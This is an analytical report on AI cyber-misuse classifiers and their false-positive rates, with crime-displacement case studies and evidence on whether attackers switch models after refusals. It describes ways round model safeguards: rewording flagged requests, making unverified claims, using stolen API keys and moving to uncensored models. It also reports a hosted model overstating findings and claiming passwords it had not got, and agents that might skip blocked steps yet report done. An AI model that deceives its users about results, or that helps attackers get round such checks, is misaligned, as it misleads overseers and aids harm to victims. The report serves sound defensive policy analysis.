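With Fable 5's wide margin, the classifiers catch nearly everything in tests where nobody tries to evade them. They flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for a web browser component. But the safeguards also interfere with legitimate coding. After Anthropic added another classifier in response to the Amazon researchers' bypass, Mercor, which runs the coding benchmark APEX-SWE, found that Fable 5's score dropped by about 10 points to 54.8%, while its results on professional-services tasks barely changed. It still beat Opus 4.8 by 9.5 points, about half of its June lead. Anthropic's posts about the margin don't give the number of additional attacks it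 stops, so it is hard to judge whether the added protection justifies the loss in coding performance.

### Measured rates for Fable 5 and Opus 5

Published rates for the same model vary widely, partly because they count different things.

| Where measured | Model | What was counted | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use, early data | Fable 5 | Sessions | Under 5% |
| Intelligence Index | Fable 5 | Tasks | About 8% |
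| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fable 5 | 445 trials | 20.9% |
| Frontier-Bench v0.1 | Fable 5 | Trials | 26% |
| Frontier-Bench v0.1 | Fable 5 | Calls to the model | 42% |
| Frontier-Bench v0.1 | Opus 5 | Trials | 4% |
| Frontier-Bench v0.1 | Opus 5 | Calls to the model | 5% |

The figure of under 5% comes from Anthropic's launch post and covers all of Fable 5's classifiers, including those for biology and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. It is the share of sessions in which any classifier intervened, rightly or wrongly, though people often treat it as a false-positive rate. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports the 8% figure, which comes from the independent tester Artificial Analysis and covers a composite of ten tests.

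Terminal-Bench consists of 89 coding tasks in a command-line environment. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on each task five times, and about 93 of the 445 trials triggered a safety refusal, after which Opus 4.8 finished the task. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5, the same model without these safeguards, and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. The fallbacks therefore seem to have removed about 70% of Fable 5's underlying advantage over Opus 4.8.

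On Frontier-Bench, a newer set of 74 tasks, the share of flagged calls is higher than the share of flagged trials because flagged trials involved more calls than average. An agent can trigger the same classifier many times on one task. Published rates are directly comparable only if they use the same unit, whether calls, trials or sessions.

None of these benchmarks is a random sample of real work, and some flagged tasks may belong to classes that Anthropic intends to block. Anthropic says this is true of ProgramBench, which tests whether a model can rebuild a program from its compiled form. Fable 5's cyber classifiers block this task, so Anthropic didn't report a separate Fable 5 score. A programmer might still have ordinary reasons to rebuild a program this way.

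Providers' choices strongly affect how often safeguards intervene, as the difference between Fable 5 and Opus 5 shows. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* predicted that the classifiers would intervene about 85% less often than on Fable 5. This fits the results on Frontier-Bench, where interventions fell from 26% to 4% of trials. Part of the change was a new rule, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, that allows the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the readable form of a program that its developers normally have. The model is still not allowed to look for them in compiled programs, a method more common among attackers.

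Anthropic could be more lenient with Opus 5 partly because the model is less dangerous. It finds vulnerabilities almost as well as Mythos 5 but is substantially worse at turning them into working attacks. When Anthropic released the more capable Fable 5.1 in September, it also allowed searches of source code but kept a wide safety margin. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, though its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

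### Why security staff meet more blocks than the average user

An average over all users is a poor measure of how often safeguards interrupt security staff, because they are a small minority. If they accounted for 2% of sessions, Fable 5's classifiers could interrupt every one of those sessions and the overall rate could still be under 5%.

Practitioners' reports suggest that the rate is higher among security staff. One told SecurityBrief UK that legitimate requests triggered Fable 5's safeguards significantly more than 5% of the time, and that terms central to routine defense, such as references to publicly catalogued flaws, often triggered them. SC Media cites similar public complaints from researchers, including Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team. These reports don't include counts, and people are more likely to post about a refusal than about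 an ordinary answer. Anthropic also deliberately blocks some of the work that offensive research teams do.

Anthropic's billing rules also suggest that its safeguards have a higher false-positive rate for cybersecurity than for some other categories. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for Opus 5 and 5.5, says that the company charges for some requests blocked before the model answers, but only in the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, which do not include cybersecurity.

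According to the same page, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them. This puts incident responders at particular risk of being blocked. The 2024 models refused none of the students' requests about log analysis, but a log from a real intrusion may contain thousands of lines full of attack commands, and pasting it in could trigger the classifiers. This may be part of what happened to Hugging Face.

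How much a block disrupts work depends on where it happens. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 normally answers instead, which may be good enough. Software that calls the model through the API gets no answer unless the customer has set up a fallback. Campbell and colleagues worry about automated defenders in particular. A person can retry or do the job by hand, but an agent might skip the step and report that it has finished, leaving the system exposed.

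### Most blocked requests can be legitimate

If attacks are rare enough, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks will be legitimate. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are malicious, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. It would block 95 malicious requests and 4,995 legitimate ones.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
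| Legitimate | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

About 98% of the blocked requests are legitimate, or 53 for every malicious one. The overall block rate also provides almost no information about how many attackers there are, because the classifier would block 5,000 requests instead of 5,090 if none were malicious.

Whether the classifier is worth using despite so many false blocks depends on what each outcome costs. If a false block wastes $20 of someone's time, the 4,995 false blocks cost about $100,000. The classifier is then worth using if each attack it stops would have caused more than about $1,050 of damage on average. A single ransomware attack can do far more than that. Most malicious requests probably lead to nothing, but the average can still be high because, as Linder and colleagues point out, a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share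 of the harm.

Blocking 95 requests may prevent fewer than 95 attacks, because attackers may switch to another model. If half of them get equally good help there, the classifier prevents only half as much damage, and the break-even point doubles to about $2,100.

A wider safety margin needs its own calculation. Suppose that, among 100,000 requests of which 100 are malicious, it raises the share of malicious requests caught from 95% to 99% and the share of legitimate requests blocked from 5% to 15%. It then stops four more malicious requests but wrongly blocks 9,990 more legitimate ones, or about 2,500 for each malicious request stopped. If each false block costs $20, those four requests would have to cause an average of about $50,000 of damage each to justify the change. The original classifier could therefore be worthwhile even if the wider margin isn't, though both could be worthwhile if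 the additional attacks stopped are especially dangerous.

The assumption that every false block costs $20 is the weakest part of this example. If 50 of the original 4,995 false blocks hit people responding to a break-in, and each cost $5,000 because it slowed the response, those 50 would cost $250,000, more than twice as much as all the others combined. The break-even point would rise from about $1,050 to about $3,700 per attack. A provider could therefore do more good by preventing those 50 blocks than by halving the rest.

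## What happened when earlier security measures moved crime or restricted defenders?

How much harm a classifier prevents depends partly on how much of that harm moves elsewhere. Criminologists call this displacement, and they have spent decades measuring it in crime after someone protects a target. They usually find no sign of it, and when some crime does move, it tends to be less than the protection prevented. The results vary a lot, and the reasons they vary are more useful for judging AI safeguards than the average is.

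### How often crime moves

Criminologists classify displacement by what the offender changes. A burglar who finds new locks on one street might try another street, come back at a different hour, pick a house without the locks, break in another way, or switch to shoplifting.

Security measures can also reduce crime beyond the places they protect. On the Kirkholt public housing estate in England, a prevention project reduced burglary across the whole estate, including in homes that received no extra protection, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes research guides for police. In *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, Clarke and Weisburd attribute such spillovers to offenders being unsure how far the new risk extends and overestimating how much less rewarding the crime has become.

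*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder or riskier. The evaluations contained 574 checks for whether crime had moved. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks, and benefits spread beyond the measure's target in 27%. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down 572 of the checks by type of displacement.

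| Type | What the offender changes | Checks | Displacement found | Spillover protection found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offense | Kind of crime | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | Victim or object | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Tactical | Method or tool | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Temporal | Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

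Displacement and spillover are tied overall only because of the first row. In the other 300 checks, displacement was clearly more common (28% versus 17%). An attacker who switches AI models is changing tools, and only 49 checks covered changes of method or tool.

The amount of crime that moves matters more than how often any moves. If a measure prevents 100 burglaries on one street but causes 30 more on the next, 30% of the prevented burglaries have moved, but there are still 70 fewer overall. Guerette and Bowers could compare the two amounts in 13 of the studies, and on average the measures still reduced crime after accounting for what had moved. Older reviews had similar findings. Of 33 studies that Eck reviewed in 1993, only three found substantial displacement.

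These figures may be too low. Evaluators normally look for displaced crime nearby, because the police have data there, and can easily miss an offender who has moved to another jurisdiction or switched to internet fraud. The reviewers also recorded only whether the evidence was consistent with displacement, which is a loose test. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises readers to treat the numbers as a general guide.

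Still, much crime doesn't move. A shoplifter who occasionally steals from the local supermarket is unlikely to travel across town when the store installs better security. Many offenders know only a few places and methods, and learning new ones takes time, so even a determined offender may commit fewer crimes for a while. The Center expects opportunists to move less than career criminals and people who steal for money or to pay for drugs.

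### Whether thieves can see the protection

LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden inside a car, with nothing on the outside to show that it's there. If someone steals the car, the owner calls the company, which activates the transmitter so that trackers can follow the signal. Two countries introduced LoJack in different ways, with very different effects on car owners who didn't have it.

In the United States, any car in an area with coverage might have had a LoJack transmitter, so thieves had to treat every car as a risk. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that LoJack's arrival was associated with a sharp fall in car theft in central cities and a smaller fall in the rest of the state. Other crimes hardly changed. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, a summary of the research, reports that theft rates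 fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach after LoJack arrived. These are total changes, so they may include the effects of other events in those cities. Ayres and Levitt estimated that less than 10% of LoJack's total benefit went to the people who paid for it and the rest went to everyone else.

Ford had an exclusive agreement to install LoJack in Mexico. From 2001, it installed the device free in certain new models in four states, and its dealers advertised which models had it. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurers' theft reports from 1999 to 2004 to estimate how thefts changed for four groups of cars.

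| Cars | Thefts per year before | Estimated change per year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoJack models in LoJack states | 247 | −119 | 2 |
| The same models in other states | 42 | +22 | 5 |
| Other models in LoJack states | 3,873 | −298 | 236 |
| Other models in other states | 824 | +42 | 49 |

Thefts of protected cars fell by 48%, while thefts of the same models in unprotected states rose by 52%. The increase was concentrated in the nearest states, where the risk of theft for these models rose by 156%. Gonzalez-Navarro concludes that 18% of the prevented thefts moved across state lines, probably because buyers of stolen parts wanted parts for particular models.

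That 18% covers only the first two rows, and the estimates for other car models are much less certain. In the last row, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 54 fewer thefts a year to 138 more, and an increase of 138 would cancel the whole gain. But the third row is consistent with a large additional fall. An earlier draft, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), used a different statistical model and somewhat different data, and concluded that most of the prevented thefts had moved. The evidence for the direction of the effect is fairly convincing, but the exact share is uncertain.

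The second-year results support the idea that visibility made the difference. After the first year, owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the service, and only 60% did. Thieves couldn't tell who had stopped paying, and the reduction in theft shrank only from 51% in the first year to 44% in the second. However, thieves may not have known that owners could drop the service.

A refusal from an AI model is more like the Mexican program, since the attacker learns immediately that this model won't help and can try another. Monitoring that leads to a later ban or police report is harder to see in advance. If the comparison holds, providers that don't disclose what they monitor may also deter some misuse of their rivals' models, but only if attackers believe that somebody acts on the results.

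### Whether a close substitute exists

Chips make payment cards much harder to counterfeit, but they don't protect online or telephone purchases, where the buyer only supplies the card's details. A criminal who can no longer use a copied card in a shop can instead use stolen card details online or by phone.

The United States adopted chip cards late but quickly. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, report that chip payments rose from 3.2% to 26.4% of the value of in-person card payments between 2015 and 2016. Over the same period, in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total card fraud increased by about $0.4 billion.

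People were also spending more online, so the increase in fraud doesn't show that chips made it worse. The published fraud rates imply that remote spending grew by about 11%. At the 2015 rate, that growth alone would have added about $0.4 billion of remote fraud, leaving about $0.8 billion of the increase unexplained. In-person fraud fell by almost the same amount, so nearly all of that fraud may have moved to remote payments.

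This is probably too pessimistic. Card fraud was already growing faster than card spending before most Americans had used a chip, rising from about 8 to 11 cents per $100 between 2012 and 2015, counting cash withdrawals. Some of the later increase in remote fraud would presumably have happened anyway, and a single year of data can't separate that part from displacement.

Britain, which began using chip cards with PINs in 2004, provides a longer record. Losses on remote purchases rose by 243% from 2001 to 2008, but online shopping grew by 524% over the same period, according to Electronic Payments International. The rise in losses therefore does not by itself show massive displacement. Losses per pound spent online fell by roughly 45%, though this comparison is approximate because remote purchases also include orders by mail and telephone. Criminals also continued to make magnetic-stripe copies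 of British cards, which they used in countries that had not yet adopted chips.

King (2019), in *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment*, describes a similar gap in Australia. Card networks pressed shops to accept chips by 2013 and 2014, but the deadline for cash machines was the end of 2016. Counterfeit card fraud increased in the meantime because criminals could still use copied cards at cash machines. It fell sharply in 2017, after they lost that option. Losses from remote purchases kept growing and by then made up 85% of Australian card fraud.

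French banks also protected remote payments, where fraud had moved. By 2017, an extra identity check covered 41% of remote payments on French cards, by value or number, and the overall fraud rate had fallen to 5.4 cents per €100, the lowest since at least 2010. Some of the fraud may have moved again, away from cards. In Britain, where banks also strengthened their online card checks, losses from online banking fraud rose by 137% between 2011 and 2017. King suggests that criminals may have found bank accounts easier to attack than cards.

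Losses online and in shops can be compared in pounds, but terrorist attacks differ much more in the harm they do. After airports began installing metal detectors in the early 1970s, terrorists carried out fewer hijackings, but they took more hostages by other means and carried out more assassinations. Enders and Sandler (1993) established this in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, using quarterly data for 1968 to 1988 and a statistical model that followed several types of attack together. The model could show one type rising as another fell, which a study of hijackings alone would have missed.

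Sandler later told the US National Science Foundation (NSF) that when terrorists bypassed facilities and attacked people instead, there may have been fewer incidents but greater harm to people. The number of attacks can therefore be a poor guide to harm. Suppose a security measure prevented ten hijackings that would have ended without deaths, but led to three assassinations. There would be fewer attacks but more deaths. The real balance is uncertain. A systematic review summarized by Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures. The review concluded that metal detectors reduce hijackings but was less definite about displacement.

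### What switching costs

Online services resemble AI models more closely, because customers can switch to another one from home. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. DDoS-for-hire services sell these attacks to people with little technical skill, typically for $10 to $20 a month, and police have repeatedly tried to shut them down.

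*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured the results of police actions using decoy machines that attackers mistake for useful equipment. It compared the number of attacks after each action with the number expected from the trend and the season. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) did the same for a larger operation that began in 2022.

| Action | Date | Estimated fall in attacks | Duration |
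|---|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its market for these services | October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police close one large service, Webstresser | April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses; three arrests | December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| The FBI seizes the sites of 48 services; several arrests | December 2022 | 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks |
| Police seize the sites of 11 services | May 2023 | No clear effect | – |

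These reductions are real but fairly small over a whole year. A 32% fall for ten weeks equals about three weeks of normal attacks, or 6% of a year's total. The December 2022 figure may also overstate the effect of police action, because attacks often decline around Christmas anyway.

Sellers could return quickly because a new web address costs little. Of the 48 services in the 2022 operation, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 services from the second operation returned, typically within two days. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp et al., 2019) found that the operator of one service had registered a spare address six months before the FBI seized the service in 2018. Within three days, the site at the new address was among the world's million most popular.

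Customers did not move as easily. The services that returned after the first 2022 seizures got 80–90% fewer visits than before, even though most used addresses that closely resembled their old ones. About three quarters of the people who tried to visit a seized site tried only one, which suggests that many didn't know of an alternative. Small inconveniences could also deter customers. After PayPal stopped handling payments for these services, only 11% of the PayPal customers of one large service switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite.

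But the number of attacks recovered within weeks. The two largest services, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that services reported, survived both operations, and new services appeared. Vu and colleagues suggest that the first operation drove off casual customers and left a smaller, more committed group. This would explain why the second operation had so little effect. Visits to the affected services fell by 70% but recovered within two weeks.

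Displacement also depends on how much of the market a measure covers. When the FBI closed two of the three major services in 2018, the third ended up with about 60% of the remaining business. But attacks stayed below the earlier trend for ten weeks, so the third service didn't immediately gain all the lost customers.

Enforcement can also provoke offenders. After Dutch police led the operation against Webstresser, attacks on targets in the Netherlands rose by 146% for about four weeks, probably in retaliation.

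A cheaper measure worked well on casual users without shutting down any DDoS services. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people who searched for these services that DDoS attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while those on American targets continued to rise. According to Vu and colleagues, the advertisements cost a few thousand pounds, and their effect disappeared soon after the campaign ended.

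The DDoS cases suggest that a safeguard can stop many people with only a small obstacle but have little lasting effect on those who do most of the damage. How far this applies to attackers who switch AI models depends on how easily they can find and run a good enough substitute.

### Export-grade encryption

None of these measures prevented many honest people from doing their work. A driver can use a car with a tracker as before, and a chip card is no less useful to its owner. Governments have found it harder to restrict security technology without hindering honest users, because defenders need the same tools that governments want to keep from their adversaries.

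Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For much of the 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption as a military technology and generally allowed companies to export only weak versions. A typical exported web browser used 40-bit keys, while the domestic version used 128-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a determined eavesdropper to search even then, and each extra bit doubles that number. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message protected by a 40-bit key in eight days, mostly using idle time on about 120 workstations.

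Foreign customers who bought ordinary American software got the weak versions. An adversary who wanted stronger encryption could look for it outside the United States. Hoffman and colleagues counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (1999), and at least 167 of them used strong methods. The rules probably did make some foreign communications easier for American intelligence agencies to read, since many people use whatever encryption comes with their software. How much this helped the agencies is not public.

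The government relaxed the rules in 2000, but the weak modes stayed in much software. Websites had needed to support them so that foreign browsers could connect, and many operators never switched them off. In 2015 researchers disclosed two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that could let an attacker exploit the weak modes even when both sides supported strong encryption.

When researchers announced FREAK in March, a University of Michigan team found through scans that about 37% of browser-trusted secure web servers still accepted the weak mode. The National Security Agency's website was among those affected. Two months later, Adrian and colleagues reported in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015) that Logjam initially affected 8.4% of the million most popular web domains.

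These percentages measure how many sites were exposed, not how many people were harmed. An attacker also had to be able to interfere with the connection, and there is no public record of criminals using either flaw on a large scale. But an export rule that had lapsed 15 years earlier was still endangering Americans, even though it was never meant to weaken their security.

An AI model's refusal can have a similar but less direct effect. It doesn't put a defect of this kind in anyone's software, but if it causes a defender to miss a flaw or postpone a repair, the flaw remains available to any attacker who finds it, including one who never used that model.

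### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

Export controls returned to computer security in 2013. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on a list of weapons and dual-use goods their governments should license for export. That December, its members expanded the list to include tools for creating, delivering or controlling "intrusion software" (roughly, software that evades a computer's defenses to extract data or change how a program runs). They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments.

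The new text also covered technology for developing intrusion software. Security researchers worried that this would include the technical details they send one another when they discover a flaw. An American who found a flaw in a German company's product might need a licence to explain it to the company. Information already public was exempt, but this helped little because researchers normally keep a flaw private until someone has fixed it.

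The US Commerce Department proposed rules to implement the controls in May 2015 and received more than 200 comments, most of them critical. Google wrote that it might have to apply for thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. The department had said that it didn't intend to obstruct legitimate research, but the text was broad, and researchers would have had to rely on officials to interpret it generously. A large company could pay lawyers to handle the applications, but an independent researcher might have decided not to report a flaw.

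There was also some evidence of actual harm. In 2015, HP withdrew from running a hacking contest in Japan, citing the difficulty of complying with the controls there. Such contests pay researchers for unknown flaws, which the organizers then report to the software's makers. Most of the other objections were predictions, and it is unclear how much research the 2013 text prevented.

The controls had some effect on the companies they targeted. In 2016 the Italian government revoked a general licence that had allowed the spyware maker Hacking Team to export widely outside the European Union. But like a provider's terms of use, the controls mainly restrained those with something to lose, so they were better suited to stopping legal sales of spyware than to keeping intrusion tools away from attackers in general.

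The United States dropped its proposal and asked the other members to change the text. In December 2017 they agreed to exempt technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. They also narrowed the description of the controlled software so that it would no longer cover ordinary software-update tools. The United States published its own version in 2021, and it took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

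The 2017 exemptions depend on what someone is doing with the information. Officials can check this against emails, contracts and the company's reply, but a classifier has to decide within seconds, usually from the conversation alone. Governments can also write exemptions into controls on AI models, including the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to suspend two models. But models improve every few months, so four years is a long time to wait for a correction.

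## Do attackers switch to open-weight models when hosted ones refuse?

Some attackers switch to open-weight models, but most of those in published reports stayed with hosted ones. When a model refused, they usually reworded the request and tried again, and several groups used access stolen from other customers. But these reports mostly cover models that seldom refused, so they are weak evidence of what attackers would do if refusals became common.

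### An attacker who relied on DeepSeek

On July 30, 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that an attacker in Zhuhai, China, had run automated attacks with a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. The attacker's AI agent had accidentally exposed the operation's files to the internet, so Unit 42 could examine its logs and settings. The attacker had made only minor use of Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Unit 42 concluded that safeguards at the Western providers "likely" led the attacker to choose the most permissive model.

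The logs only partly support this. The Claude Code history has ten entries, all connection tests, checks of which model was running, or a request to install software. A safeguard would have had no reason to refuse any of these. The Codex chat logs are missing, but OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused some requests and that it had disabled an account it believes belonged to the campaign. The attacker therefore probably met refusals at OpenAI. It is unclear whether the refusals came before or after the attacker chose DeepSeek.

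The attacker may have had other reasons for choosing DeepSeek. Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their services in China, so the attacker had to reach them through an intermediary, while DeepSeek was available directly. The attacker also ran a news feed about software flaws that used DeepSeek to pick out the exploitable ones, and had set up four other Chinese models. Unit 42 thinks the light use of Western tools looks like someone comparing products.

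The attacker sent requests to DeepSeek's own hosted service rather than running the model privately, so the company could have logged the requests, refused them or closed the account. The attacker had found a provider that refused fewer requests, which takes no hardware and hardly any skill. For an attacker like this, the limits set by the least restrictive hosted provider may matter more than whether anyone publishes a model's weights.

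DeepSeek's model didn't achieve much. In one session it found 25,209 potential targets in China, sampled about 100, probed about 40 and attacked the three that ran vulnerable software, but all three attacks failed. Unit 42 attributes the failures to the targets' settings, so a better model might have failed too. The attacker did the confirmed damage by hand, taking data from three organizations and gaining control of programs on 11 other systems. Unit 42 noticed that the folders the attacker had opened to Codex matched these successful campaigns. If Codex helped with them, a hosted Western model contributed more to the harm than DeepSeek's did.

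### Attackers who stayed on hosted models

A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude for an espionage campaign even though it almost certainly could have run its own models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and banned the accounts over the next ten days as it found them, but it cannot see what the group used afterwards.

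Other capable groups used Claude in 2026, after Anthropic had publicized that ban. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and used Claude to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. A Chinese-speaking group that included at least two undergraduates targeted about 50 organizations and searched continuously for new software flaws.

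Several attackers worked to get access to hosted models. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Criminals connected with the ShinyHunters group, which steals data and demands payment not to publish it, used one victim's key for about three weeks. Stolen keys would be attractive whatever the model, because someone else pays the bill and appears responsible for the traffic. But another group, which attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released yet, and failed each time. That group evidently didn't think the models it could download for free were good enough.

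A similar pattern appears in AI prompt logs that attackers left exposed by mistake, described in an August 2026 study by the security research group Cisco Talos. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers mostly used closed models, some of them through compromised company accounts. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* reports that most attackers got the models to comply by making simple, unverified claims about themselves or their work.

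Neither Anthropic nor Talos could have observed many attackers who had switched from hosted models to open-weight ones. Anthropic sees only how Claude is used. Talos collected logs from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, which people mostly use with hosted models, so its sample can't show what share of attackers run models locally. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* says that more sophisticated attackers may deliberately choose open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring.

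### What attackers did after a refusal

The attacker's next step after a model refused is known in only a few cases, but these are more informative than counts of who uses which model. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes one, in which a hacker broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The table also includes two influence campaigns because they show the same choice in a different kind of misuse.

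| Attacker | Source | Response of the model or provider | What the attacker did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator in Zhuhai | Unit 42 | OpenAI refused requests and disabled an account | Used DeepSeek's hosted service, though perhaps not because of the refusals |
| Thief targeting apps inside Telegram | Cisco Talos | Refused to look for flaws | Switched to an uncensored model |
| Builder of a DDoS tool | Cisco Talos | Built the basic tool, then objected | Kept arguing with the same model |
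| Hacker of at least 14 companies | Uren | Flagged ten requests | Reworded them and continued |
| Russian-run radio campaign in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | Refused to name real people as militants | Attributed the claims to anonymous sources |
| Seller of election manipulation in Malaysia | Anthropic | Refused several requests | Negotiated milder wording |

Only the Telegram thief clearly switched models because of a refusal. The thief first spent a lot of time trying to persuade the original model. The uncensored one then worked quickly, and the operation went on to copy a database with more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records. For this attacker, the refusal caused a delay and little else. (An uncensored model can run on someone else's service, so even this need not have been a move to the attacker's own machines.)

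The others may have stayed because rewording was easier than switching. Uren's hacker needed more than 1,000 sessions, and at most one in 100 was flagged as a policy violation (one by GPT-5.2 and nine by Opus 4.5). Anthropic's Opus models had no blocking cyber classifiers at the time, so the hacker had little reason to look elsewhere. The case therefore doesn't show what attackers do when hosted models block them.

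Fable 5 would be a better test, since its classifiers block far more. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models during the period its September report covers. All the cyber cases involved the less restricted Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The safeguards may have deterred attackers, or Opus may have met their needs. Fable 5 was also available for only the last part of that period, and Anthropic suspended it for over two weeks in June. Still, the pattern is consistent with refusals first pushing attackers toward a more lenient hosted model, sometimes from the same company.

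### Did banned state groups move to their own machines?

Cisco Talos makes a much stronger claim in a separate essay, that state-sponsored groups "simply moved their research to self-hosted, unconstrained models" after losing access to the leading hosted models. The essay names no group, incident or source in support.

The claim is plausible. An intelligence agency can afford the hardware and has good reason not to send its plans to a foreign company that might read them. A group that switched to running models on its own machines would disappear from providers' reports, so the lack of published examples isn't strong evidence against the claim.

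The documented cases don't show attackers switching to open-weight models. The Zhuhai operator lost an OpenAI account and used a hosted model, and Unit 42 describes this person as an opportunist, not as part of a state group. The Russian espionage group was still using Claude in 2026, and it is unknown whether Anthropic's bans later drove it to run its own model. The essay's word "simply" is also hard to reconcile with its own account of self-hosting, in which buying the necessary chips can take months and most security teams lack the staff to run them. State groups would find this easier than an ordinary company would, but it would still take substantial work.

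### What attackers lose by switching

Hardware is the most obvious cost, though attackers can partly avoid it by renting. The Talos essay describes companies such as Together AI and Baseten, which run a customer's chosen model on their own machines without adding refusals. But the attacker would again depend on a provider that could keep records and close the account, so full independence requires owning or controlling the machines.

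Convenience also affects whether attackers switch. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80% of them had used Claude Code, which comes ready to run commands and edit files. Someone who downloads a model's weights has to find or build software that does this.

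That obstacle is shrinking. The Zhuhai operator used an open-source program called Hermes Agent to run DeepSeek's model, and Anthropic reports that public attack frameworks now reproduce much of what the Chinese state group had to build in 2025. Guru and colleagues found that the most dangerous accounts stood out for the software that chained the model's actions together, not for the number of techniques they used. A group that has built such software can probably connect it to a different model, so the attackers who get the most out of AI may also find it easiest to switch.

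How much capability an attacker loses by switching to an open-weight model depends on how long the model has to work without help. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, each of which has to succeed. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the attack 36% of the time, about three times as often as a model that gets each step right 90% of the time (12%).

Attackers can partly make up for a weaker model's lower success rate by trying again. If the attempts are independent, three attempts with the weaker model have a 32% chance of at least one success, nearly as good as one attempt with the stronger model. The extra attempts take computing time and give defenders more chances to notice. Attackers can also check the model's work between steps, as they had to in the 2025 espionage campaign, where Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords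 that didn't work. A less capable model would probably need more checking, which reduces the number of targets a small group can attack at once.

### What providers lose when attackers leave

A provider can study misuse of its hosted model in detail, but nobody could produce a comparable analysis of attackers who run models on their own machines. Guru and colleagues analyzed 13,873 recorded actions and found that the share of accounts they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, mostly because more attackers were using Claude for work inside networks they had already entered. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and the researchers included only accounts with detailed enough records. Anthropic used the results to update its classifiers.

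Providers can also act on misuse they detect. After detecting the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic notified affected organizations and the authorities. Anthropic also caught some influence campaigns while their organizers were still preparing them. OpenAI disabled the account it links to the Zhuhai operator before Unit 42 shared any information with OpenAI.

If an attacker moves to a private machine, all of this stops, and investigators have to rely on evidence from the victims or on the attacker's mistakes. Both Unit 42 and Talos got their logs because attackers had left files exposed. A careful attacker would leave much less to find.

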